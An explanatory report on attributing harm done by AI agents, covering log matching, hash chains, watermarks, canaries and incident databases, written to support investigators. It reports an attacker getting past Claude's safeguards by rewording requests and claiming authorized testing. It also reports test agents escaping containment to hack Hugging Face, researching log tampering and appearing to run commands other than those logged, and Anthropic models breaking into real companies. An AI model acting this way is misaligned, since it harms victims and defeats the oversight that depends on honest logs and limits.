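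Comparing rare strings can replace much of the work of matching log entries by time. Hugging Face and OpenAI compared stolen credentials and a server name, so they didn't have to line up thousands of requests by timestamp.

Even a perfect match between B and P leaves out any retries that A's software made by itself, which only A's log would explain.

### A stolen Claude installation

The fullest public example of an operator's log is an attacker's, described in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a 2026 report by the security research group OALABS. The attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack others. The friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. Because Claude Code and Codex were running on the server, the directory contained their full session logs, including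 the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and the requests that the models' safeguards blocked. There were more than 1,000 sessions, and the researchers had Claude build a program to help sort them.

The logs and other files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies and identified the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. They also showed how much a person had directed the agents, which a victim can't see from outside. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker preferred vague instructions such as "recon this" and let Claude work out the rest. He told the agents that he was carrying out an authorized security test. The safeguards flagged only ten policy violations across all the sessions, and he got past most of those flags by rewording the request.

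OALABS also found that the attacker had copied Claude onto the server instead of installing it. Some of the files and sessions concerned website design and were months older than the break-in. When the researchers put the sessions in order, they found that the installation had belonged to a software developer. Somebody broke into the developer's machine on February 2, 2026, and on February 16 copied the whole Claude server to a machine the attacker controlled. The session logs recorded the copying because the attacker had used Claude to do it. After that, the developer and the attacker were using the same Claude instance.

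If the copy kept the developer's login, Anthropic's call log would have shown the attacks under the developer's account. The attacker's directory also held archives of other stolen Claude installations, so he probably worked this way regularly.

The same logs also contained evidence of the attacker's identity. He asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile, and later confirmed his home IP address while asking about a possible break-in on one of his own machines. Help Net Security reports that the researchers, who also had other evidence, believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. The résumé alone would have been weak evidence, because the logs mixed two people's work and anyone can ask an agent to edit someone else's résumé. His home IP address makes the identification much stronger.

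The logs did not show whether he made any money. Claude estimated the stolen data's value and suggested ways to profit from it, including extortion, but no session confirmed a sale or payment. He may have failed, or he may have made a deal where the agents could not record it.

### Detecting changes to a log

The attacker could have edited or deleted those logs before anyone copied them. An agent might do the same, and the agents in OpenAI's tests had researched how to do it, according to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026). An operator who seems honest might also quietly change an embarrassing entry after receiving a complaint.

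A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash for each log entry also depends on the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose A's log has 1,000 entries, and entry 2 records an instruction to retry without limit. After the flood, someone at A changes it to "retry three times", so the text no longer matches h(2). If the person replaces h(2) with a correct hash of the new text, h(3) no longer matches, because it was computed from the old h(2). The same is true of every later hash up to h(1000).

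A hash chain doesn't prevent tampering by someone who can rewrite the whole log. A computer can recalculate 1,000 hashes in a fraction of a second, and the altered log will then pass every internal check. The change can be detected only if someone else has the original final hash and compares it with the new one. An agent that can run commands on the machine may be able to rewrite the log this way, so it must not be able to change the stored copy of the latest hash. The logging software could regularly send that hash to a separate system that accepts new hashes but never replaces old ones.

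The less often the software sends a hash, the more log entries the agent could rewrite unnoticed. If the software sends one a minute while the agent makes forty requests a second, the agent could rewrite up to 2,400 of the most recent entries. The hash reveals practically nothing about the log, so A could deposit it with P, or with an outside service, without disclosing its business.

A matching hash proves that the log hasn't changed since the hash left A's machine, but not that the entries were true or complete. If an agent appears to run one command while running another, as some of OpenAI's agents seemed to do, the chain will preserve a misleading entry, and an investigator would need B's log to discover it.

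### Written reasoning as evidence of cause

Investigators can rely too heavily on an agent's written reasoning because it appears to explain an action, while the rest of the log only records it. Anthropic concluded that it had done this with Claude's reasoning in its first account of its 2026 incidents.

Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) goes further in *Agentic artificial intelligence*, its February 2026 guidance. The guidance states that a language model does not reason at all, but reproduces ways of breaking down tasks that it learned from its training data. An investigator doesn't have to settle that question, because a model's explanation can be incomplete or biased even if the model does reason, as people's explanations often are.

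Some of an agent's written reasoning still deserves weight. If an agent writes down a plan to break into a company and then carries it out, investigators can confirm the plan from the tool log. An excuse is harder to confirm, because the agent might have done the same thing without that reason. Investigators can also use the reasoning to find the right part of the log. If A's agent wrote that it was following an instruction on a web page, they can check whether any page it read contained one.

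The best way to test an agent's explanation is to change the circumstance it mentions and run the agent again. Suppose A's agent wrote that it kept sending requests because B's pages were incomplete. Investigators could replay the session 100 times with the incomplete pages and 100 times with complete ones. If the agent kept sending requests in 95 of the runs with incomplete pages and 3 of the runs with complete ones, the incomplete pages raised the probability from 0.03 to 0.95, which would be good evidence that they were a cause, whatever the agent had written. If the counts were 95 and 90, the explanation would be mostly wrong.

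Hu and colleagues recommend this sort of replay, along with records of which tools an agent used and what permissions it had. Replay requires a very detailed log. The AEPD advises organizations to keep the inputs behind a decision, the data exchanged at intermediate steps, and the settings that control the model's randomness. It also warns that a difference as small as a delayed reply from an outside service can lead an agent to act differently, so one replay proves little. Replay also requires that the exact version of the model still be available. P might have the model and the call log, but would need A's cooperation to reproduce the tools and settings.

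### How long to keep logs

Investigators have good reason to want detailed records that are kept for a long time. Hu and colleagues argue that existing records are too coarse to divide responsibility between several parties, because their designers had failures of single components in mind. Harm can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic did not find one of its incidents until August, though it happened in January, and could not have found it then if it had deleted its transcripts after six months.

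An agent's log can contain its users' private messages, passwords and medical questions, as well as details about people who never used the agent. The AEPD treats logs as a safeguard when they allow audits and discourage abuse, but as a danger when they amount to excessive surveillance, leak, or are reused for a new purpose such as training a model. In the case of the stolen Claude installation, for example, the logs identified the attacker through his résumé and home address, but they also exposed months of an innocent developer's work to him.

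The agency advises logging only what traceability and security require, replacing names with pseudonyms, and setting strict deadlines for deletion. Pseudonyms would hinder investigators little, since P could match a session with B's records under a code and look up the customer's name only after finding a match. Early deletion would hinder them much more, because the records they need to match could already be gone.

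The AEPD's most important recommendation for attribution is a "no log" policy for models that serve several purposes at once. The model's log would contain the origin and type of each request but not its content, which the organization responsible for the data would record separately for each purpose. In the kettle example, P would have the time and origin of its two calls, but not the request for kettle 12 or the broken page. B and P could hardly match their records by content, and only A would have a detailed record.

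This arrangement is sensible if the operator is honest, because its customers' data would no longer accumulate at P. It is a poor one if the operator is hostile or has lost its log, since the provider's copy would then be the only one available. The same AEPD guidance also asks organizations to record the information that agents process, the sources they access and the services they use. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should hold the content. For tracing harm across organizations, it is very important that someone other than the operator has a copy.

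The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but only for high-risk systems. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Their providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that minimum (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Under Article 26(6), deployers, who are roughly the operators, have the same six-month minimum (appliedAI Institute, *Record keeping*).

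These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that compares kettle prices falls into neither group, so these articles would probably never oblige A to keep a log. They also do not cover P merely because it hosts the model.

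For most agents, how long the provider keeps the content of calls depends largely on its terms with its customer. B isn't a party to those terms and can't know how long it has before the content is deleted. A provider could delete content early as a rule but preserve a session as soon as a victim reports a harm. That would help B, which noticed the flood the same weekend, if B could find out in time which provider to ask. It would not have helped the victims in the Anthropic cases who never noticed a break-in.

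## Watermarks, model fingerprints and canaries

In the kettle example, firm B and provider P could match their logs because one page had broken off at an unusual length. Investigators can't count on such luck, so researchers have designed signals that make matching easier. A watermark is a statistical signal that a provider places in a model's output. A model fingerprint is a trait of the output that shows which model produced it. A victim looks for both in what the agent sends. A canary is a distinctive signal that someone places in content the agent will read. The provider then searches for it in its log of the model's input. A match there is useful because only the provider's records link a session to an account.

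### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to leave a pattern in these picks:

1. The software uses the previous token to set a random number generator.
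2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share of the vocabulary is γ.
3. The software raises the score of every green token a little, then picks the next token as usual.
4. Later, a detector that can recreate the lists counts the green tokens in a text.

Someone who writes without these lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector computes

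z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a surplus that arises by chance. A detector that reports a watermark whenever z is above 4 will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the green share of the model's text to 65%. A 200-token text then has 130 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of about 4.2. A 20-token text has 13, compared with 10 expected by chance, and its z-score is about 1.3. About 13% of unmarked texts of that length would have at least 13 green tokens, so the result is almost worthless as evidence. At this watermark strength, the detector needs about 180 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.

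The formula is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it produces more false positives than expected when every green list has the same size. Assigning each token to a list independently allows an exact test.

### Why an agent's commands carry little signal

A watermark needs places where the model could equally well have chosen another word. In a sample paragraph in Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026), only 8 of 55 words are likely to be such places. A command such as "fetch the page for kettle 12" has even fewer, because the tool name, address and item number all have to be right. If the watermark raised the share of green tokens in an agent's commands to only 55%, the detector would need 1,600 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.

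B would not receive those tokens anyway, only the web request that A's software makes from them. The watermarked text stays in P's log, where the watermark is unnecessary because P already knows which model it ran.

Watermarks are more useful when an agent sends long passages of prose to outsiders. The agent that harassed customers to stop them from cancelling, for example, would have left them with plenty of text to test for a watermark.

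### Watermarks in use

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that new Claude models would carry a version of Google's method, SynthID-Text. The method uses a secret key and the preceding few words to make word choices that would otherwise depend on an ordinary random number. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that watermark their text, although six older ones may not do so reliably under some settings.

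Anthropic made the change to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. About 190 organizations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

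These rules protect people from mistaking AI content for human work, so they cover little of what an agent does to another company's server. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exclude web requests, browser actions, source code and messages that only machines read. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code also exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens. An agent's long emails to customers would normally need a mark, but the flood of requests to B's shop would not.

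Even a victim with a long text may be unable to test it for a watermark, because AI labs tightly control their detectors and keys (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. A shop with a complaint would probably have to go through one of these groups, and might also have to find out which company's detector to use. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, so that nobody has to try each one in turn.

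Outsiders struggle to confirm that a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The published test asks a model to finish similar sentences many times and looks for consistent shifts in word choice. It found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten configurations, though Anthropic said the model had one. A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable and little in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven in a way that broke the study's own rules, so Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift about as large.

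After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing anything, so a watermark is the most likely explanation. Still, the redesigned test used almost 5,000 responses to study Fable alone, and a victim can't use it to find out who wrote a particular email.

### From the model to the account

Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the conversation. A victim who found it in a harassing email would learn that Claude had probably written or edited the text, and could go straight to Anthropic instead of asking every provider. Anthropic would still have to find the right customer among all those who use the model.

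Chocron and colleagues conclude that watermarks can show at best which model produced a text. This is true of Claude's watermark, but a watermark could also identify the account. Researchers have designed watermarks that encode a number, which a provider could use to identify an account, or the provider could give each account its own key. With a million accounts, testing one text against every key at a threshold of z = 4 would produce about 30 false matches. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but require longer texts. Account watermarks would also let anyone with the detector discover that two anonymous texts came from the same customer, which is a good reason not to use them on everyone.

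A provider could instead keep a record of what its models write and search that record when a victim complains. The EU code lists logging and what it calls fingerprinting as optional measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes fingerprinting as reducing a piece of content to a short descriptor that the provider can check later, even if someone has altered the content. If the provider also stored the session with each descriptor, which the code does not require, it could trace a harassing email to an account.

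### Watermarks in an agent's actions

Victims often see an agent's actions but not its words, so several research groups have tried to watermark the actions. An agent can often do its work in several equally good ways. For example, A's agent might check kettles before toasters or the reverse. A watermark can use a secret key to bias such choices, and a detector with the key can then look for the pattern in a record of the agent's actions.

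*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several ways to watermark an agent's behavior. Agent Guide makes certain actions slightly more frequent. *AgentMark* (2026) hides an identifier in the agent's planning choices without changing how likely each action is at each step. Other methods mark an agent's memory or the route it takes through its tools. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) tries to recover an agent's identity even when the conditions around it change.

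These methods could in principle identify an operator, because whoever sets up the agent can choose the identifier. But they need many free choices. If each choice were between two equally good actions and the key raised the probability of the favored one to 65%, the detector would need about 180 choices, by the same arithmetic as for words. B received thousands of requests, but most could have been automatic retries, which involve no choice by the model.

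The operator also has to want the watermark. Much of this research is meant to help owners prove that someone has copied their agent, which a criminal has no interest in doing. Watermarks can also be forged. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) demonstrates a forgery attack and a defense that makes forgery much harder but does not stop every attempt to copy a watermark. The paper calls watermarks "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure", so an investigator should give a watermark less weight than a valid cryptographic signature.

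### Model fingerprints

An investigator can sometimes identify a model without the provider's help by asking it chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. A developer can also train a persistent signal into a model's weights and later use it to recognize the model.

Fingerprints could help most with self-hosted open-weight models, which have no provider to ask. Police chatting with a scam agent might identify its model, and therefore the model's developer, but not who was running the scam. With a hosted model, all customers' agents share one fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't identify the customer. The method also requires answers from the agent, so it wouldn't work on A's price checker, which only fetches pages.

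### How a canary leads to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that uses canaries to find the account. It involves the provider, the operator, the agent, the victim and an authority, which is an organization that providers have agreed to answer, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or a hosting company. The authority places the canary and asks the providers to search for it.

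Suppose the company that hosts B's website acts as the authority during the flood:

1. **Inject.** The hosting company adds an invented stock code, "7T4Q19", to the kettle page.
2. **Request.** It notes that the agent fetched the page at 2:31 a.m. It sends each provider the code and a short time window around 2:31, wide enough to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. **Search.** Each provider searches the text that its models received during the window. P finds the code in session 481.
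4. **Return.** P produces a ranked list of matching sessions. It can warn A, slow or suspend the account, or give the authority information for an investigation or legal process.

P does not reveal unrelated sessions to the hosting company. A doesn't have to cooperate and, unlike with signed requests, its agent doesn't have to identify itself.

Chocron and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that the signal must come from the authority and travel into the provider's logs. B and P could match the broken kettle page without planting anything, and the credentials that linked the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations worked much like accidental canaries. But a planted canary lets the authority choose a string that nobody else is likely to have. There are more than 2 billion possible six-character codes made of letters and digits. If each of 50,000 sessions contained one random code,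 the chance that any of them would match B's would be about 1 in 44,000.

A perfect match can still identify the wrong agent. If the hosting company put the code on the public kettle page, other customers' agents would also receive it, and the providers would report those agents' sessions. The company should show the code only to the addresses sending the flood.

The authority also has to get the canary to the agent. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can put the canary in a reply. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go. An agent might return to the same page, work through a list of a company's employees, or choose targets of a certain type. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, so the authority doesn't find the agent, but it doesn't accuse anyone else either. B's case is easy because A's agent keeps coming back to the same shop.

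### Canaries that depend on meaning

An exact code works only if it reaches the model intact. Ordinary software might drop it when summarizing a page or garble it when transcribing a call, and a hostile operator might remove it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose. These properties can survive a change of wording. The provider detects them with a classifier, a small model trained to recognize each property.

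A single property, such as the caller being angry, identifies nobody, because many callers are angry. The authority therefore secretly draws k properties from a list of n and works them all into what the agent reads. The provider reports a session if it detects at least m of the k. If n is 30 and k is 5, there are 142,506 possible sets. If m is 3, the session still matches when two of the five properties are lost.

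To build a list of properties, the researchers had a language model suggest candidates, then measured how often each occurred in 500 ordinary items. They discarded the rare ones, which would look suspicious, and the very common ones, which would reveal little. They also looked for properties that matter to the agent's task, so that an operator who removes them also removes information the agent needs.

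### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings:

- **Conversations:** They generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations between people and an agent. The signals were habits of writing in the human side of the conversation.
- **Web pages:** They planted signals in a sample of 10,000 real pages and used about 200,000 unmarked pages to measure false matches.
- **Hacking exercises:** An agent attempted 15 purpose-built web security challenges, each with a hidden piece of text to find. The signals were in the challenge pages.

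When the operator did no filtering, the search recovered every code the researchers placed in a conversation or a challenge. Codes on web pages were harder to get to the model because the agent's software often processes a page before the model reads it. Even when another language model had extracted the page's content, codes in the visible text reached the model more than 60% of the time.

The table gives the results for semantic canaries with five secret signals. "Rephrased" means the operator's software reworded everything without a list of the properties that might be signals. "Targeted" means the software had the full list, but no information about which five the authority had drawn.

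| Setting | Signals needed (m) | Found, no rewriting | Found, rephrased | Found, targeted | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Semantic canaries survived rephrasing fairly well, but targeted rewriting defeated most of them in conversations. Canaries in web pages held up best, because a page's purpose is clear from many places, including its headings, menus and text, while a conversation offers fewer chances to detect each signal.

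More signals make recovery more reliable. With nine in each conversation, targeted rewriting reduced recovery from 100% to 84.7%. It also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, which would seriously handicap a scammer's agent. In the hacking exercises, rewriting more than halved the share of challenges the agent solved. These results support the idea that evasion makes an agent less effective. But the researchers measured this loss with more than five signals, so they can't say how much an operator would have sacrificed to get the 19.2% in the table.

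Some of the high recovery rates may be overestimates. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifiers had more text in which to find the signals. The hacking results with five signals come from only 28 marked sessions. The conversations were synthetic, and no commercial provider searched its real logs.

### A hundred false matches

A false-match rate that looks small can be a serious problem when a provider searches many sessions. With nine signals and a threshold of six, the search found 79.0% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of the unmarked ones. Suppose 50,000 sessions are active at a provider during the time window, and one belongs to the agent:

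expected false matches = 50,000 × 0.002 = 100

The provider would return about 100 unrelated sessions and have a 79% chance of also returning the right one. Each session on the list would have less than a 1% chance of being the agent's. If the authority also asked two other providers of the same size, it could expect 200 more false matches.

The list is still useful, because a person can review 100 sessions but not 50,000. Chocron and colleagues present it as a starting point for review, and it does not justify suspending an account. The provider can shorten it with ordinary evidence, such as which sessions visited B's shop. If only 50 of the 50,000 had, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.1.

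The authority could also plant a second, newly drawn set of signals and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the errors were independent, the results would be:

- false matches: 50,000 × 0.002² = 0.2
- chance of finding the agent's session: 0.79² = 62%

If only one session matched twice, it would then probably be the right one, but the search would miss the agent more often. A third planting could reduce these misses. If the provider accepted sessions that matched at least two times out of three, it would find the agent 89% of the time, with an expected 0.6 false matches.

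The errors are probably not independent. Some sessions naturally contain many of the properties, particularly if they are long or cover several subjects, and these sessions are more likely to match a second set. The hacking exercises provide some evidence of this. An average unmarked session triggered the classifiers for 6.3 of the 28 properties. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would have matched at least five of seven secret signals. The measured rate was 3.8%, nearly five times as high.

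Those figures come from 150 sessions and measure one search, so they don't show how often a false match would recur. If 20% of the falsely matched sessions matched again, 20 innocent sessions would remain after the second planting instead of 0.2. The second search may also miss the real session if the first did, because software that removes the signals from one message will probably remove them from the next. A provider would need to test repeated planting on its own traffic before relying on it.

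Exact codes largely avoid this problem, so the protocol is most convincing for careless operators such as A. Against hostile operators, the protocol can narrow a search, but the authority will usually need other evidence to complete the search.

### When the protocol cannot be used

The agent must use a hosted model, though it can be an open-weight one that the operator rents from a hosting company.

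The provider must also cooperate and must still have the text its models received. Some providers may refuse requests or be in countries where the authority has no influence. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and exclude the case where it works with the operator.

The authority must reach the agent while it is active. In the Anthropic cases, canaries could not have helped the companies that never noticed a break-in. A canary might have given Hugging Face the missing link to OpenAI, but only if Hugging Face had planted it before the attack ended on July 13 and OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

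Finally, providers have to trust the authority. A government could plant canaries on a dissident website to find out whose agents read it, and a company could do the same to a competitor. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers check who is making each request and why, limit the number of requests, and keep records for auditors. They leave open who would decide which organizations qualify. They also recommend a review before any action against an account, requiring stronger evidence when a false match could do more harm. For example, a provider might warn an operator after one match with an exact code, but require much stronger evidence before giving a customer's name to the police.

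## Incident records and public incident databases

Other organizations can learn from a harm traced to an agent only if someone records it where they can find it. Several public databases collect AI incidents for this purpose. They make earlier cases easy to find, but they rarely include the evidence linking an act to a session or an account, and their totals are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm.

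### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
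- harm to property, communities or the environment

Harm to property includes an organization's financial losses and damage to its reputation, so the failure of firm B's shop was an incident. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, and near misses count as hazards.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A near miss can therefore be an incident in this database but only a hazard under the OECD's definitions. To count as a near harm, an event must have come close to causing harm, and something outside the AI system must have prevented it. For example, it is a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually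 not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

A vulnerability that nobody has exploited is normally an "issue" in the AI Incident Database. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm.

Three borderline events show how much depends on these choices:

| Event | OECD definitions | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a company's system and takes nothing | Incident if the company suffers a loss, such as the cost of an investigation; otherwise a hazard | Probably an incident, because the guide treats actual unauthorized access as enough |
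| Something blocks an agent that is trying to get in | Hazard | Incident if a real target came close to harm and something outside the AI system prevented it |
| An agent does harm that the victim never notices | Incident | Issue until somebody detects it, then an incident |

A blocked attempt is the hardest case to classify. If the model's own safeguards stop the attack, the AI Incident Database would usually not count it. If a victim's firewall stops it, the attempt could count because the firewall is outside the agent. But the database's guide for editors also warns against treating every blocked probe as a near harm, so an editor would have to judge how close the agent came to causing harm.

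Whether an unnoticed harm gets recorded depends less on the definitions of an incident than on whether someone with the relevant records discloses it. The break-ins by Claude models became public only because Anthropic disclosed them.

### How each database works

Anyone can submit a published source, such as a news article or a company's disclosure, to the AI Incident Database. A human editor checks whether the database already covers the event and, if it does, attaches the source to the existing entry. Editors also add later lawsuits and apologies to that entry because they are consequences of the same event. They label a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. They tag an entry as involving an AI agent only if there is evidence that the system carried out several consequential steps through tools or permissions, not just because a company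 markets it as "agentic".

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in 2025:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
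3. The models also classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

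AIAAIC, an independent repository, has a wider scope than the other two because it covers controversies as well as incidents, and ordinary algorithms and automation as well as AI. Like them, it depends on information that is already public or that somebody volunteers.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has a more private system. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymized data. MITRE (2024) based the format on STIX 2.1, an existing standard for exchanging information about cyberattacks. The format covers the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. These details would be more useful to an investigator than a news summary, but outsiders can't see them or count the incidents.

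The OECD's monitor is the largest incident database, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in 2026, according to the OECD. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, but the total is somewhat lower if editors have merged entries.

The share of recorded incidents that involve agents is uncertain. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database's editor sorted the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 by theme and put 11 of them (7%) under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. That group includes some cases that don't clearly involve an agent, such as phishing websites that criminals allegedly built with Gemini, and excludes robotaxis, which have their own group. There seems to be no comparable figure for the OECD's monitor.

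### The OECD's entry on the Anthropic incidents

A language model wrote the summary and the explanation of the classification in the OECD incident monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, and the page labels both as AI-generated. If the monitor followed its usual method, the model worked from news articles rather than Anthropic's transcripts.

The entry lists the model as "Claude" with no version, although Anthropic had named Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in July. It lists no session or account. It records that the models were Anthropic's and were being tested, but omits Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. It classifies Claude's task as "event/anomaly detection", which better describes a security product than a model that broke into three organizations.

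The entry lists the cause as a misconfigured test environment, which was Anthropic's explanation in July. It omits the fourth incident and Anthropic's revised explanation from September, in which the company also blamed the models' conduct. The monitor generates a summary when it adds an event, so the first explanation reported in the press can remain in the database after the developer has revised it.

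### One intrusion, ten entries

The OECD's monitor has at least ten entries on the Hugging Face intrusion, dated between July 20 and September 6, 2026. The earliest, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), does not name a developer. A day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names OpenAI and GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who found only the first entry would think the attack was still unattributed.

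Some later entries cover reactions to the intrusion. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is about a pause in OpenAI's work. Others group the intrusion with separate events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) includes incidents at Meta and Anthropic.

OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the incident to a test of a new mode in OpenAI's coding agent, but according to the entry's own machine-written explanation, no harm or incident has occurred. OpenAI itself attributes the intrusion to its ExploitGym tests.

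The four-day limit probably explains many of the duplicates, but not all, because two entries have the same date, July 28. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) lists one additional victim, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists four other platforms. OpenAI had reported access to four accounts on four services, which is less serious than breaching the services themselves.

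The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the intrusion, *Incident 1604*, with a named editor and 12 attached reports. The reports include statements from Hugging Face and OpenAI, news articles, and a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published in September. The editor's dated notes cover the case from the agents' escape to that reconstruction. The entry lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer, and the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified pre-release model.

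The entry does not identify any session or account. Its list of harmed parties omits Modal's customer, although one of the attached articles is about the attack on that customer. The official incident date is July 11, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's first disclosure, but the logs that Hugging Face later analyzed begin on July 9.

### What an incident report should contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate why an agent caused harm, modelled partly on how aviation investigators classify human error. They divide the contributing factors into three groups:

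- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent works. They include training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular task. They include the user's request, the available tools, and the information the agent reads.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a suitable action, or to carry the action out.

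System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which immediately precede the harm. In the flood at B's shop, the software's unlimited retries were a system factor. A's instruction to keep trying and the half-loaded pages were contextual factors. The agent's cognitive error was one of understanding, because it mistook a half-loaded page for one with a missing price. Each factor suggests a different remedy, and different companies would have to apply them.

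This level of detail also helps distinguish incidents that look alike. Mythos 5 treated real companies as parts of a simulation, which is a failure of understanding. Opus 4.7 recognized that a company was real but assumed it had permission to attack it, which is closer to a failure of decision-making. The OECD's entry attributes both incidents to the same misconfiguration. Ezell and colleagues don't claim that agents think as people do.

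They recommend that an incident report include:

- the non-sensitive parts of the activity log, or a redacted version
- the exact version of the model and of the system around it
- links to public documentation
- settings needed to reproduce the run, such as those that control randomness
- the tools, their versions, what they allowed the agent to do, and what access they required

Developers and deployers should retain more than this and give it to investigators on request. Ezell and colleagues ask them to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and pseudonymous user and session identifiers. They should also record changes between versions, how the agent gained access to each tool, each tool's state before and after use, and any errors. In severe cases, investigators may need secure access to the model itself.

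The paper suggests a default retention period, with extensions when an investigation begins or when agents do risky work, such as making purchases. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. A victim who took six weeks to identify the provider might find the records already deleted. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing by default.

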